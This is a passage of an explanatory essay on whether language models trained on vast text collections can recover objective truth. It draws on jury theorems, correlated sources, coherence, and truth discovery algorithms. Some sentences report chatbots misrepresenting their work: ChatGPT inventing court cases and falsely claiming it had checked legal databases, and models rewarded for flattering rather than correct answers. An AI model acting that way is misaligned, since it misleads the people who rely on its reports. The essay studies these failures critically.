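# Can learning from very large text collections recover objective truth?

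## The claim and the argument for it

Large language models, which power ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, are computer programs that learn to produce text by training on much of the public internet, along with books, journals and computer code. Because this is far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, some people expect the models to become a source of objective truth, meaning what is true regardless of what anyone says or believes. Others reply that the text also contains people's errors and disagreements, and that a model trained on it can only reproduce what people say.

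The claim comes in three strengths:

1. The weak claim: a system trained on enough text is right more often than most people.
2. The middle claim: such a system is right wherever its sources settle the matter.
3. The strong claim: such a system is right on every question that has a knowable answer.

Testing the weak claim takes only a list of questions, a sample of people and a count of correct answers. The claim is modest, since a good encyclopedia would outperform most people on the questions encyclopedias cover, even while repeating mistakes its contributors shared. The middle claim is that the system correctly decides any question for which the text contains enough evidence, even if most of the text gets it wrong. The strong claim covers everything knowable, whether or not the text contains evidence for it. Taken literally, it is false of any system that can only read, because such a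 system can't learn the number of coins in a jar in somebody's kitchen if nobody wrote it down, although anyone there could count them. The serious dispute is over the middle claim, and over how far past it a system could get by reasoning or experiment.

### How developers make such a system

A corpus is the whole body of text on which developers train the system. Software cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine these probabilities. In training, known as next-token prediction, software runs through the corpus and slightly adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

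The usual penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. The model is therefore penalized heavily for treating something in the corpus as nearly impossible. The formula does not take truth into account, so where a document contains a falsehood, the model gets a lower penalty for predicting the falsehood.

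Next-token prediction alone produces a program that continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training, a later round of training on example dialogues, human ratings or tasks with checkable results. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in 2022, 40 English-speaking workers compared alternative outputs and marked the best, with instructions to favor helpful, truthful and harmless ones. OpenAI then adjusted the model toward their choices. On checkable tasks, such as doing a sum or writing a computer program that must pass tests, the reward depends on whether the result is correct, not on anyone's opinion.

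Most current chatbots can also search the web, retrieve documents and run code while composing an answer. They can therefore draw on pages fetched moments earlier as well as the text they were trained on months before.

### Truth, consensus, frequency and evidence

An answer can match the objective truth, the consensus (what most sources, or most qualified sources, assert), the most frequent statement, or what is knowable from text, meaning what the corpus contains enough evidence to settle. All four are the same for the boiling point of water at sea level, but they can all differ on other questions.

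Suppose the keeper of a small lighthouse first lit its lamp in 1842. Hundreds of travel websites, all copying one old brochure, give the year as 1850. The few maritime historians who have written about the lighthouse agree on 1845, the year of its first official inspection. Two ships' logs from 1843 record the light, and a library has scanned them, but no historian has cited them. The keeper's diary gives the exact day, but it is in an attic and has not been scanned.

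In this example, the true year is 1842, the most frequently stated year is 1850, and the consensus of qualified sources is 1845. The corpus shows only that the lamp was burning by 1843, which proves the historians wrong but doesn't establish the exact year. To satisfy the middle claim, a system would have to find the two logs, give them more weight than hundreds of websites and several historians, and output "by 1843, exact year unknown". To satisfy the strong claim, it would have to output 1842. The diary would establish that year, but no reader of the corpus could reach it except by luck.

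### The five premises

The argument for the claim runs as follows:

1. The question has an answer.
2. The corpus holds the evidence for that answer.
3. False statements scatter, while true ones agree.
4. Training picks out the agreement.
5. The system outputs what training has picked out.

If all five hold for a question, the system's output on it is true. The reasoning is that people who write about the same world make different mistakes about it, so across millions of documents the mistakes follow no common pattern, and the documents have in common only the world they describe. A program that has to predict all the documents will do best by finding what they have in common.

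The middle claim covers only matters that the sources settle, so it assumes the first two premises and depends on the other three. The strong claim also requires the corpus to contain the evidence on every knowable question, and the jar of coins is a counterexample. The weak claim requires the premises to hold only often enough for a model to beat the average person.

Some questions have no single answer to find. People may agree on every fact about Bach and Beethoven and still disagree about who was the greatest composer, because they apply different standards. "Is a tomato a vegetable?" has one answer in botany and another in the kitchen, so it must be split into two questions before anyone can answer it. The first premise is false for such questions, and more text will not help. It is true for questions whose answers are merely unknown, though the two kinds can look alike.

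The evidence can be missing because nobody recorded it, because the record is on paper or access to it is restricted, or because the event took place after the developers had gathered their corpus. Web search solves the last problem if someone has published something about the event. Munn, Magee and Arora, three critics of AI's claims to truth, give the example of a machine trained only on European texts from before 1500, which would place the earth at the center of the universe. The example is good, but it doesn't separate the texts' claims about the heavens from the question of whether the planetary observations in them were enough to refute those claims. A corpus can contain the evidence for a truth that hardly any of its sentences state.

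The premise about scattering is intuitively appealing. A seven-digit telephone number has millions of possible wrong versions, so when several people independently recall the same number, they have probably recalled the right one. But this works only when errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake does not make another's more likely. The travel websites share an error because they drew on the same brochure. A common misunderstanding, a mistranslation or an organized campaign can also produce shared errors, and a false account built around a single story may be as internally consistent as the truth.

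Training penalizes a model only for errors in predicting text, so optimists need to explain why it would pick out agreement. They answer that a great deal of text reports on the world, including log files, measurements, industry statistics and research papers, and that a model that captures the structure behind these reports will predict them better than one that memorizes each separately. Fiction and fact also tend to differ in style, so a model can keep them apart. This is plausible, but the model also has to predict the horoscopes in the corpus. The fourth premise is false if training produces a system that reproduces the most frequent statement, as in the picture of a model as a weighted vote over its documents. It is also false if the system keeps a separate set of facts for each kind of document and gives none of them priority.

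Finally, a model might distinguish true statements from false ones internally and still output the false ones. Human raters may prefer a confident or flattering answer to a correct one, and post-training then reinforces what they prefer. A model's owner may steer it toward the owner's opinions. The wording of a question can also lead the model to produce the wrong kind of text. For example, a question written in the style of a conspiracy forum may get a reply in the same style.

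Even uncommon failures can matter. If each premise fails on one question in twenty, and no two fail on the same question, the argument leaves a quarter of all questions uncovered. The system may still answer many of those correctly, for instance by calculation, but not for the reason the argument gives.

### Forecasts, promises and doubts

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, predicted that many people will come to treat chatbots as a "truth oracle" in about a decade, although he co-wrote the skeptical book *AI Snake Oil*. He made the prediction in a keynote to a conference on computation and journalism, reported that October by Lichtenberg (2026) in *'AI Snake Oil' author sees chatbots evolving into a 'truth oracle'*. His reason is mainly technical. He said that the view of chatbots as mere next-word predictors is out of date, because today's systems combine a language model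 with tools that search, retrieve and compute, and mistakes that were common a year earlier, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", have become rare. He expects his young children may never know the unreliable chatbots that adults know, much as Wikipedia went from an untrusted reference to a fairly authoritative one.

Narayanan added that he was not calling the change inevitable or good. His forecast is also about what people will rely on, and people can rely on an oracle that is wrong. On accuracy, his view is closest to the middle claim. He thinks "virtually all" questions of the kind "who is running for this office?" will go to chatbots, and he leaves contested questions to journalists. Lichtenberg cites a 2026 Pew survey that found 10% of Americans already treating chatbots as an oracle. On Narayanan's own example, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election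 Information* (Van Green, 2026) found that 8% of U.S. adults used chatbots for information about that year's elections. A low figure in 2026 is weak evidence against a forecast about the mid-2030s, but it does show that better tools had not yet changed where most people look.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, has gone further and promised products that pursue the truth. In an interview broadcast in April 2023, he announced a "truth-seeking AI" that would shun political correctness, according to The Star's *Musk says he is out to create 'truth-seeking' AI* (2023). A May 2024 recruiting post quoted by Fortune (2024) said xAI's mission required "maximally rigorous pursuit of the truth, without regard to popularity or political correctness". When xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, in October 2025, Musk said the goal of both Grok and Grokipedia was "the truth,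 the whole truth and nothing but the truth", but conceded in the next sentence that "We will never be perfect", according to Dawn's *Musk launches Grokipedia to rival 'left-biased' Wikipedia*. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) of May 20, repeatedly describes xAI's mission as developing "truth-seeking artificial intelligence", according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. Governments have also begun to ask for AI that is neutral or truth-seeking.

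Musk's most specific proposal was for Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding what was missing and deleting errors, and for xAI to retrain the model on the result. His reason, as Ngo (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*, was that there was "far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data", which he wrote on June 20, 2025. He also asked X users to send in "divisive facts", which The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* explains as statements that are politically incorrect but true.

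The diagnosis is fair, because next-token prediction will absorb errors in the corpus if they agree with each other. But the cure is circular, because Grok would already have to tell errors from truths to correct the corpus, and it learned from the uncorrected version. Contributions from X users add another group of sources with its own leanings. Grokipedia had a simpler form of this problem. *Elon Musk's 'Grokipedia' cites Wikipedia as a source* (Paoli, 2025) reported that xAI generated some of Grokipedia's content from Wikipedia, the encyclopedia Grokipedia was meant to replace, so agreement between the two on that content isn't evidence that either is right.

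Munn, Magee and Arora doubt that "truth" names any single thing in these systems. They start from four textbook theories: a statement is true if it corresponds to reality, if everyone agrees on it, if it fits with other accepted statements, or if it proves useful. Then they look for each theory in the making of InstructGPT. Training on the corpus favors whatever predominates there, which treats truth as agreement. The instruction to prefer helpful answers treats truth as usefulness. The raters rely on correspondence when they use what they know about the world, such as that things fall downward, and on fit when they judge unfamiliar claims by what they already believe. The finished system blends these into one smooth and confident statement, which hides the disagreements that went into it.

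They illustrate this with a small experiment. They gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT models of every available size the words "Two plus two equals", in 100 queries, and allowed one word in reply. The larger models did worse, answering incorrectly up to a quarter of the time. The likely cause is George Orwell's novel *1984*, in which the Party can declare that two and two make five, a line that people quote far more often than any other wrong sum. Answers to "One plus one" and "three plus three" varied much less. Post-training with human ratings removed the error from all models but one. ChatGPT never made the error, and it correctly answered "Five" when they asked what the Party announces in the novel.

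Munn, Magee and Arora speak of the "literary truth" of the wrong answer, but it is plainer to say that the novel contains the sentence and the sum is still four. Described this way, the experiment is evidence against the fourth premise, because next-token prediction alone led the model to give a much-quoted falsehood as the answer to a sum. It is also some evidence that post-training can correct such errors. This one was easy to correct because every rater can add two and two, whereas raters who had never heard of the lighthouse could not have corrected its date. Their broader critique, that no stage of the process aims purely at correspondence with reality, does not show that the outputs fail to correspond to it. They themselves want future systems to test claims against some kind of reality, and reject only the hope of a master list of truths from which to train. OpenAI had no such list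 either when it announced ChatGPT in November 2022, and said the model's plausible falsehoods were hard to fix because there was "currently" no source of truth.

The sociologist Steve Fuller is more optimistic about the blending. In MediaPost's *Steve Fuller And The Trouble With Truth* (2026), he suggests that AI's mixing and matching of quotations might produce something that "effectively is the truth". If "effectively" means that people will come to accept the mixture, Fuller is predicting a new consensus, and a consensus can be as wrong as the historians' 1845.

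Even if the middle claim were true, a reader would have to know when to rely on it, because answers aren't labeled by whether the sources settled the question. In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher Magnus argues that chatbots undermine five ways people ordinarily judge an unfamiliar source: its authority, its style, the plausibility of its claims, its record on things they already know, and its agreement with other sources.

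Magnus argues that a chatbot lacks authority because it has a model of discourse but no independent model of the world. A language model trained on everything people write about chess, including gossip, may play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or produce an anecdote about Bobby Fischer. In one experiment, a model trained only on records of Othello games formed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that in a chatbot, any such representation would be one more pattern within a model of discourse. His real-life example is from 2023, when a judge fined two lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked whether the cases were real, and ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked legal databases, to which it had no access.

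This part of the argument is the most dated. Magnus, writing in 2023 and 2024, said that genuine citation requires ordinary database queries, which chatbots with search tools can now make. He lists Narayanan among the writers who have called chatbot output "bullshit", meaning speech produced without concern for truth. Narayanan used the word for ChatGPT in 2022 but now talks of oracles, in large part because of the tools added since.

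The objection about style has held up better. People who write like physicists usually know some physics, because they picked up the language while learning the subject. A model trained on expert prose can learn the language whether or not it learns the subject. *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026) describes a recent case. Rosenbaum's book on truth went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Afterward he found 26 quotations in it that did not hold up, some of them invented by AI, though professional editors had read them and seen nothing odd.

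Judging a claim by its content helps only to rule out the absurd. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an obscure label from the philosophy of science, and it credited the idea to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which the thesis's name alone shows is wrong. If it had named three people with the right surnames, a reader would have had no reason to object. The same case is evidence against testing a source on familiar topics first. ChatGPT could give a good account of inductive risk, a much-discussed topic closely related to the thesis, and then go badly wrong on the thesis itself. A chatbot is quite likely to become unreliable just where the reader's knowledge runs out, since both tend to happen on topics about which little has been written, whereas with a human expert this would be a coincidence.

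A reader can also compare a chatbot's answer with other sources. Magnus argues that consulting several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than consulting one once, and that a reader who goes on to check a range of traditional sources hardly needed the chatbot. Chatbots trained on much the same text are likely to share many of its errors. The same worry applies to the documents in the corpus, whose agreement is evidence of truth only to the extent that their authors did not copy from each other or from the same source.

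## When agreement among many sources is evidence of truth

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematics of agreement begins with the Marquis de Condorcet, who proved in 1785 that a large enough group of mediocre judges is almost always right. His theorem, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), rests on three assumptions:

1. There are two possible answers, and one of them is correct.
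2. Every judge has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is above one half.
3. The judges' errors are independent.

Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties). If *p* is 0.6 and there are three judges, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 11 judges, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101, about 98%. If websites met Condorcet's assumptions, the majority of a few hundred would almost always be right, even if each site were right only 60% of the time.

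The theorem also implies that when each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 11 judges is right about 25% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2%. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found a similar effect when they asked art professionals to price twentieth-century artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and each applied this knowledge to an unfamiliar picture, so the vote counted the same background information many times.

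When a question has more than two possible answers, the correct one can come first even if most sources are wrong, as long as their errors scatter. It only needs to be more common than each wrong answer. Suppose 30% of sources give the right date for an event and the rest spread evenly over ten wrong dates, at 7% each. Aksu (2026) proves a lower bound for such votes in *Odds Law*, which implies that 200 independent sources of this quality would put the right date first at least 95% of the time. This is the best case for the premise that false statements scatter while true ones agree. The premise fails if the errors gather on one date, as they did for the lighthouse.

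Condorcet also assumed that all judges are equally good. If they differ, the majority can still approach certainty as long as the judges are good enough on average, but a bigger group may then do worse than a smaller one. An expert who is right 90% of the time does better alone than in a vote with two people who are each right 60% of the time, because their majority is right only 79% of the time. Adding poor sources to a good one therefore makes sense only if the poor ones get less weight, and a simple count weights all sources equally.

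### Sources that err together

The inference from agreement to truth depends most on the assumption that sources err independently, which is also the least realistic assumption. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated". Statisticians measure the violation by the correlation *r* between two sources' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two sources are always right or wrong together.

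Take *n* sources that are each right with probability *p*, and consider the share of them that is right on a given question. If their errors are independent, the variance of this share is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, so the share settles close to *p*. If every pair of sources has correlation *r*, the pairs add their covariances, and the variance becomes *p*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*, as *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives step by step. The number of independent sources that would have the same variance is

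*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For 1,000 sources with a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is 1,000/100.9, or about ten. Adding more sources hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*. A million sources with the same correlation still count as about ten. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, similarly found that, for numerical estimates, a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

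*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates roughly how often the majority will be right by using the effective number in place of the real number of voters in a bell-curve approximation. By that method, if 1,000 sources are each right 60% of the time, with a correlation of 0.1, the majority is right about 74% of the time. If the sources were independent, the majority would practically never be wrong.

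It is only a rough idea, though, because how the sources depend on each other also matters. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) describes a case in which all sources copy a single original on some questions and judge independently on the others. If they copy on one question in ten, every pair has a correlation of 0.1, as before. But the majority is now right about 96% of the time, because it is almost always right on nine questions out of ten and as accurate as the original on the tenth. So when the average correlation is low, the majority may still be much less reliable on a few questions than on the rest, and the average doesn't show which ones.

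Correlation between sources does not make a typical source less accurate. If all the sources are copies of each other, their majority is exactly as accurate as any one of them. On questions where sources are usually wrong, copying even helps, because the majority of a group of independent sources would be wrong more often than a single source.

Holding fixed whatever the sources have in common may not restore Condorcet's result. Two historians who never met but relied on the same inspection register are independent once we take the register as given, because their remaining errors, such as misreading a line, are unrelated. But the theorem also requires each historian to be right more than half the time given that particular register, and they won't be if the register is misleading. Holding more common causes fixed makes independence more plausible but makes it less plausible that everyone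 remains competent. Dietrich and Spiekermann's own theorem allows for this. It assumes only that people are competent by any given margin more often than they are incompetent by the same margin, and it concludes that larger groups do better but that even an infinitely large one can be wrong. In the limit, the majority is right as often as the shared evidence points the right way, plus half of the cases in which the evidence points neither way. If the evidence misleads on one question in five, the majority will be right on at most four in five, however many people read it.

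Agreement is most likely to provide something like Condorcet's certainty when each source gathers its own evidence. Several doctors might run separate tests on the same patient, for example, or chemists might analyze separate samples of the same liquid. A good deal of text reports evidence gathered this way. But the doctors' tests may all come from the same faulty batch, so even here independence is a matter of degree.

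### What makes errors in text agree

Sources can agree without being independent, most obviously because they copy. Websites take a date from a brochure, an encyclopedia summarizes a textbook, and a student essay summarizes the encyclopedia. Writers who copy nothing may still share an informant, as when ten newspapers send reporters to interview the same police spokesman. A translation can have the same effect. When the astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli reported *canali* on Mars in 1877, he meant channels, but English writers translated the word as "canals". Readers who knew no Italian could not tell that the translation had added the suggestion that someone built them.

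A shared prejudice produces agreement even between people who have had no contact. If an epidemic breaks out in two countries and each blames foreigners, newspapers in both will agree about the cause. Shared concepts and methods have the same effect even without prejudice, since scientists trained in one technique will all miss what it can't detect.

Citations can spread an error widely, as they did with a letter about opioids. In January 1980, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a single paragraph in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In the records of 11,882 hospital patients who had received at least one narcotic, they found four well-documented cases of addiction among those with no history of it. The letter contained nothing about people who take opioids at home for months or years. *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung et al., 2017) examined 608 citations of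 the letter and found that 72% used it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, while 81% did not mention that the patients had been in the hospital. Hundreds of papers by qualified authors thus appeared to support a reassuring claim about opioids in general, but their references led back to one set of hospital records that had no bearing on long-term use.

People who count opinions for themselves can also be misled. Mayo-Wilson (2013), in *Reliability of Testimonial Norms in Scientific Communities*, modeled scientists who each test one pill on patients and rely on their contacts for the truth about all the other pills. If everyone adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen contact, and nobody misreports anything, the whole community eventually believes only truths. This can fail if everyone instead adopts the majority opinion among their contacts. In a tight group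 whose members start with the same false belief, each member sees a majority for it and keeps it, and an outsider with the right answer is always outvoted. The random rule works because members occasionally adopt the opinion of a single well-informed contact, even when most of their other contacts disagree.

Machine-written pages are a newer cause, because many of them come from a handful of models trained on much the same text. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much the mistakes of nine models from seven developers overlap. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the answer key was the majority label among 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not have raised that above about 2.6. All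 nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the models agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for equally accurate independent judges.

The answer key in that study is a majority opinion, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. Counting those readings as correct would change the error rates but would not make the models more independent. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) tested AI models on trading signals and found a correlation of 0.96, which made their votes equivalent to those of 1.03 independent voters. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if the votes had been independent. If a thousand websites publish the output of such models, their statements will add perhaps two or three independent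 opinions to a future corpus.

Someone who knew which sources depend on each other could correct for that dependence, and some algorithms try to detect copying from the data. Kohli found that simpler corrections helped little. Standard methods of weighting the judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's real accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges, even when the methods had access to the right answers.

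### Coherent reports and unreliable witnesses

Sources more often make statements that fit together than repeat each other word for word. For example, one witness may say that John was at the crime scene, another that he owns a gun, and a third that he paid a large sum into his bank the next day. Philosophers call this fit coherence, and they have argued for decades about whether it is a sign of truth. The question matters for a corpus because a program that looks for the account on which most documents fit together relies on coherence.

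The American philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the classic argument in 1946. He imagined "relatively unreliable witnesses" who independently tell the same story. Each report may be weak evidence, and the story may be initially improbable. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if false witnesses independently chose the same story, just as it would be if several people misremembered a telephone number in the same way. Lewis required each witness to have at least a little credibility. Laurence BonJour rejected this condition in 1985, writing that Lewis's own example shows "that no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required". If BonJour was right, we could infer truth from agreement among documents even if we knew nothing about their reliability.

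By Bayes' theorem, each independent report multiplies the odds that a story is true by a factor equal to the probability of the report if the story is true divided by its probability if the story is false. Suppose the story starts at odds of 1 to 99 and each witness is three times as likely to tell it if it is true. After four witnesses the odds are 81 to 99, or a probability of 45%, and after ten they are about 600 to 1. Lewis was right that weak reports can add up to near certainty. But if witnesses are just as likely to tell the story when it is false, the factor is 1, and the odds stay the same however many of them tell it.

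Agreement between such witnesses would be no evidence either way, because it would be equally astonishing whether or not the story was true. BonJour's view is tempting because we do find such agreement astonishing. In real life, though, we would suspect that the witnesses knew something after all or had talked to each other, which means that we had not ruled out their being reliable. According to the philosopher Erik Olsson's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis was "provably right" if the dispute is put in these terms. Some philosophers reject the terms. Michael Huemer, who published the first such proof in 1997, later decided that it had used the wrong definitions of independence and of a worthless report. BonJour himself has gradually moved away from his theory.

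A more modest hope was that, among sets of reports from witnesses with some credibility, a more coherent set would at least be more probable. Testing this requires a measure of coherence. One candidate, the overlap measure, divides the probability that all the statements are true by the probability that at least one of them is. Another divides the probability that all are true by the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose two witnesses both say "Steve did it", and two others both say "Steve, Martin or David did it". The overlap measure gives both pairs the maximum score of 1, because each pair agrees completely. The second measure gives a higher score to the pair that named only Steve, because agreement on something so specific is more striking.

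Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann argued in 2003 that no measure of coherence can always identify which of two sets of statements is more likely to be true. They constructed two sets of three statements, one more likely to be true if the witnesses are fairly unreliable and the other if they are more reliable. A measure of coherence depends only on what the witnesses say, so it ranks the two sets the same way at every level of reliability, and at some level that ranking is wrong.

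Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, found a simpler case, with two witnesses who independently say exactly the same thing. Each of them is either completely reliable or completely unreliable, and we don't know which. An unreliable witness makes the statement with a probability equal to its prior probability, whether or not it is true. If *h* is the prior probability of the statement and *r* now stands for the probability that a witness is reliable, the probability of the statement after both reports is

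(*h* + *r*(1 − *h*))² / (*h* + *r*²(1 − *h*)).

Here are the values for a fairly surprising statement and a less surprising one:

| Probability that each witness is reliable | After two reports, if the statement began at 10% | After two reports, if it began at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 45% |
| 50% | 93% | 89% |

With poor witnesses, the less surprising statement remains more probable after they agree. With better witnesses, the surprising statement becomes more probable, because two unreliable witnesses would rarely both make it by chance. A measure that counts agreement on a surprising statement as more coherent is therefore wrong in the first row, and one that counts it as less coherent is wrong in the second. Olsson proved that every measure that distinguishes between such cases fails in this way.

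Both results hold under conditions that favor coherence. The witnesses are independent, each has some credibility, and the comparison holds their reliability fixed. Bovens and Hartmann also hold fixed the prior probability that all the statements are true, while Olsson lets it vary. Olsson's theorem does not rule out the overlap measure, which scores every case of full agreement as 1 and so never ranks one above another. For the same reason, the measure cannot help decide which of two unanimous stories to believe. According to Olsson, Bovens and Hartmann's example likewise does not rule out a measure that gives their two sets equal scores.

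Some critics, including Meijs and Douven in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence* (2007), have looked for ways around the results. One way is to hold more things fixed in the comparison, but holding enough fixed would make the connection between coherence and truth true by definition. Others accept the results and argue that they matter less than they seem to. Staffan Angere ran computer simulations and found that, for almost all the measures in the literature, the more coherent set is usually also more probable. This is a good reply where a rule of thumb is enough, as in detective work.

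Whether agreement among sources is evidence of truth depends on how reliable the sources are, and a corpus doesn't come with that information. Two novels by the same author may be perfectly consistent with each other, and so may the publications of a sect. Before we can count agreement among documents as evidence, we need some reason to think that what their authors wrote depended on the facts.

### The surprisingly popular answer

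Even when most people are wrong about something, it is possible to find the truth if one can ask them an extra question. Prelec and colleagues give an example of such a mistaken majority. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes because they know it is a large, historic city in the state. A minority knows that the capital is Harrisburg.

Their method asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted. When the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them. Those who say no know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they expect to be outnumbered because many people don't know this. Almost everybody therefore predicts a large vote for yes, and the actual vote is smaller than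 predicted. RetailWire reports McCoy's description of one group of MIT students, in which about a third said no, while the group had predicted 23%. "No" was therefore the surprisingly popular answer, though it lost the vote.

The method can be explained with two hypothetical worlds. In one, Philadelphia is the capital, and 90% of people say it is. In the other, it is not the capital, but 60%, still a majority, say it is. People know these percentages but not which world they live in, so their predictions of the yes vote fall between 60% and 90%. The actual vote is 60%, which is below the average prediction, so Philadelphia is not the capital. In general, the true answer gets more votes in the actual world than it would in the other, so people who don't know which world they are in underestimate its share of the vote.

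Giving confident people more weight is a more obvious remedy, but it can fail even if everyone reasons perfectly. Prelec and colleagues constructed two questions on which two-thirds of people vote yes, with yes voters 67% confident and no voters 83% confident. The right answer is yes to one question and no to the other, so no method that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. But people's predictions of the vote differ between the two questions. They expect an average yes vote of 81% on the question whose answer is no, and 42% on the other.

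The researchers tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than a simple majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split and so provided little information for the method to use. For the artworks, the method lowered the share of votes needed for a verdict of "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

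The method is guaranteed to select the answer best supported by the available evidence, which may be wrong if the evidence is misleading. The guarantee also assumes that people have a realistic idea of how the vote would go, whichever answer were true. If 2% of people think the earth is flat, but the average person guesses that 1% do, then a flat earth is more popular than predicted and the method would choose it.

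Applying the method to a corpus would require each author to predict what the others say, and ordinary text rarely contains such predictions. A travel writer who calls Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania doesn't estimate how many other travel writers would agree. The corpus also doesn't count people equally, since one person may write a thousand pages on a question while most write nothing. The closest thing to a prediction is a remark such as "contrary to popular belief" or "many people assume that it is Philadelphia". A model could learn to give these remarks extra weight, because they tend to come from people who know both the common answer and a reason to reject it. But conspiracy theorists also often say that most people disagree with them. To tell the two groups apart, a model would need the average prediction of everyone else or some independent way to judge whom to trust.

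## Estimating which sources to trust without an answer key

Truth discovery algorithms estimate which sources to trust using only their conflicting reports. The input is a table of sources, items and values, such as the departure time that each of 38 websites gives for each of 1,200 flights. The program has to estimate together which values are true and how reliable each source is, meaning how often its statements on that kind of question are true. Most of this work dates from 1979 to 2017, before large language models, but it directly addresses the problem that the optimists expect training to solve along the way.

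Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, give the height of Mount Everest as an example. The top Google results included 29,035, 29,002 and 29,029 feet. A vote would have chosen 29,035, the most common figure, but they took 29,029, from Wikipedia, as the truth. That was only the accepted figure at the time, and in 2020 China and Nepal announced a new measurement of about 29,032 feet. Because answer keys are hard to obtain, methods that work without one are useful but hard to test.

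### Weighing sources instead of counting them

Suppose for the moment that we do know how reliable the sources are. A question has two possible answers, yes and no, which are equally likely at the start, and a source is right with probability *p* whichever answer is true. As with Lewis's independent witnesses, each yes multiplies the odds of yes by a factor, here *p*/(1 − *p*), and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The best rule is therefore to give each source the weight

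log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

and choose the answer with the larger total.

With natural logarithms, a source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of ln 9, or 2.20, and a source that is right 60% of the time has a weight of ln 1.5, or 0.41. Five of the weaker sources have a combined weight of 2.03, and six have 2.43, so one good source outweighs five independent weaker ones that all contradict it, but not six. Both cases are close, since the good source is right 54% of the time when five contradict it and 44% of the time when six do. A source that is right half the time has a weight of zero. One that is usually wrong has a negative weight, so when it answers yes, that counts as evidence for no.

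Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. In the 2009 paper *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava show that with *n* equally likely wrong answers, a source's weight becomes log(*np*/(1 − *p*)). If *n* is ten, the two kinds of source have weights of 4.5 and 2.7. Two mediocre sources that agree now outweigh the good one, because they would rarely hit on the same wrong answer by chance. This is the telephone-number argument in numerical form, and it too depends on errors being scattered.

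### Guessing the truths and scoring the sources in turn

In practice the reliabilities are unknown. We could measure them if we had the true answers, but then we wouldn't need the sources. Truth discovery gets into this circle with a guess:

1. Guess the truths, usually by counting votes.
2. Score each source by how well its answers fit the current guesses.
3. Turn the scores into weights and work out the truths again.
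4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing much.

Here is a made-up case in which four guidebooks list whether five castles are open in winter. Guide D leaves out the fifth castle.

| | Castle 1 | Castle 2 | Castle 3 | Castle 4 | Castle 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide A | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Guide B | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Guide C | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Guide D | yes | no | no | yes | – |

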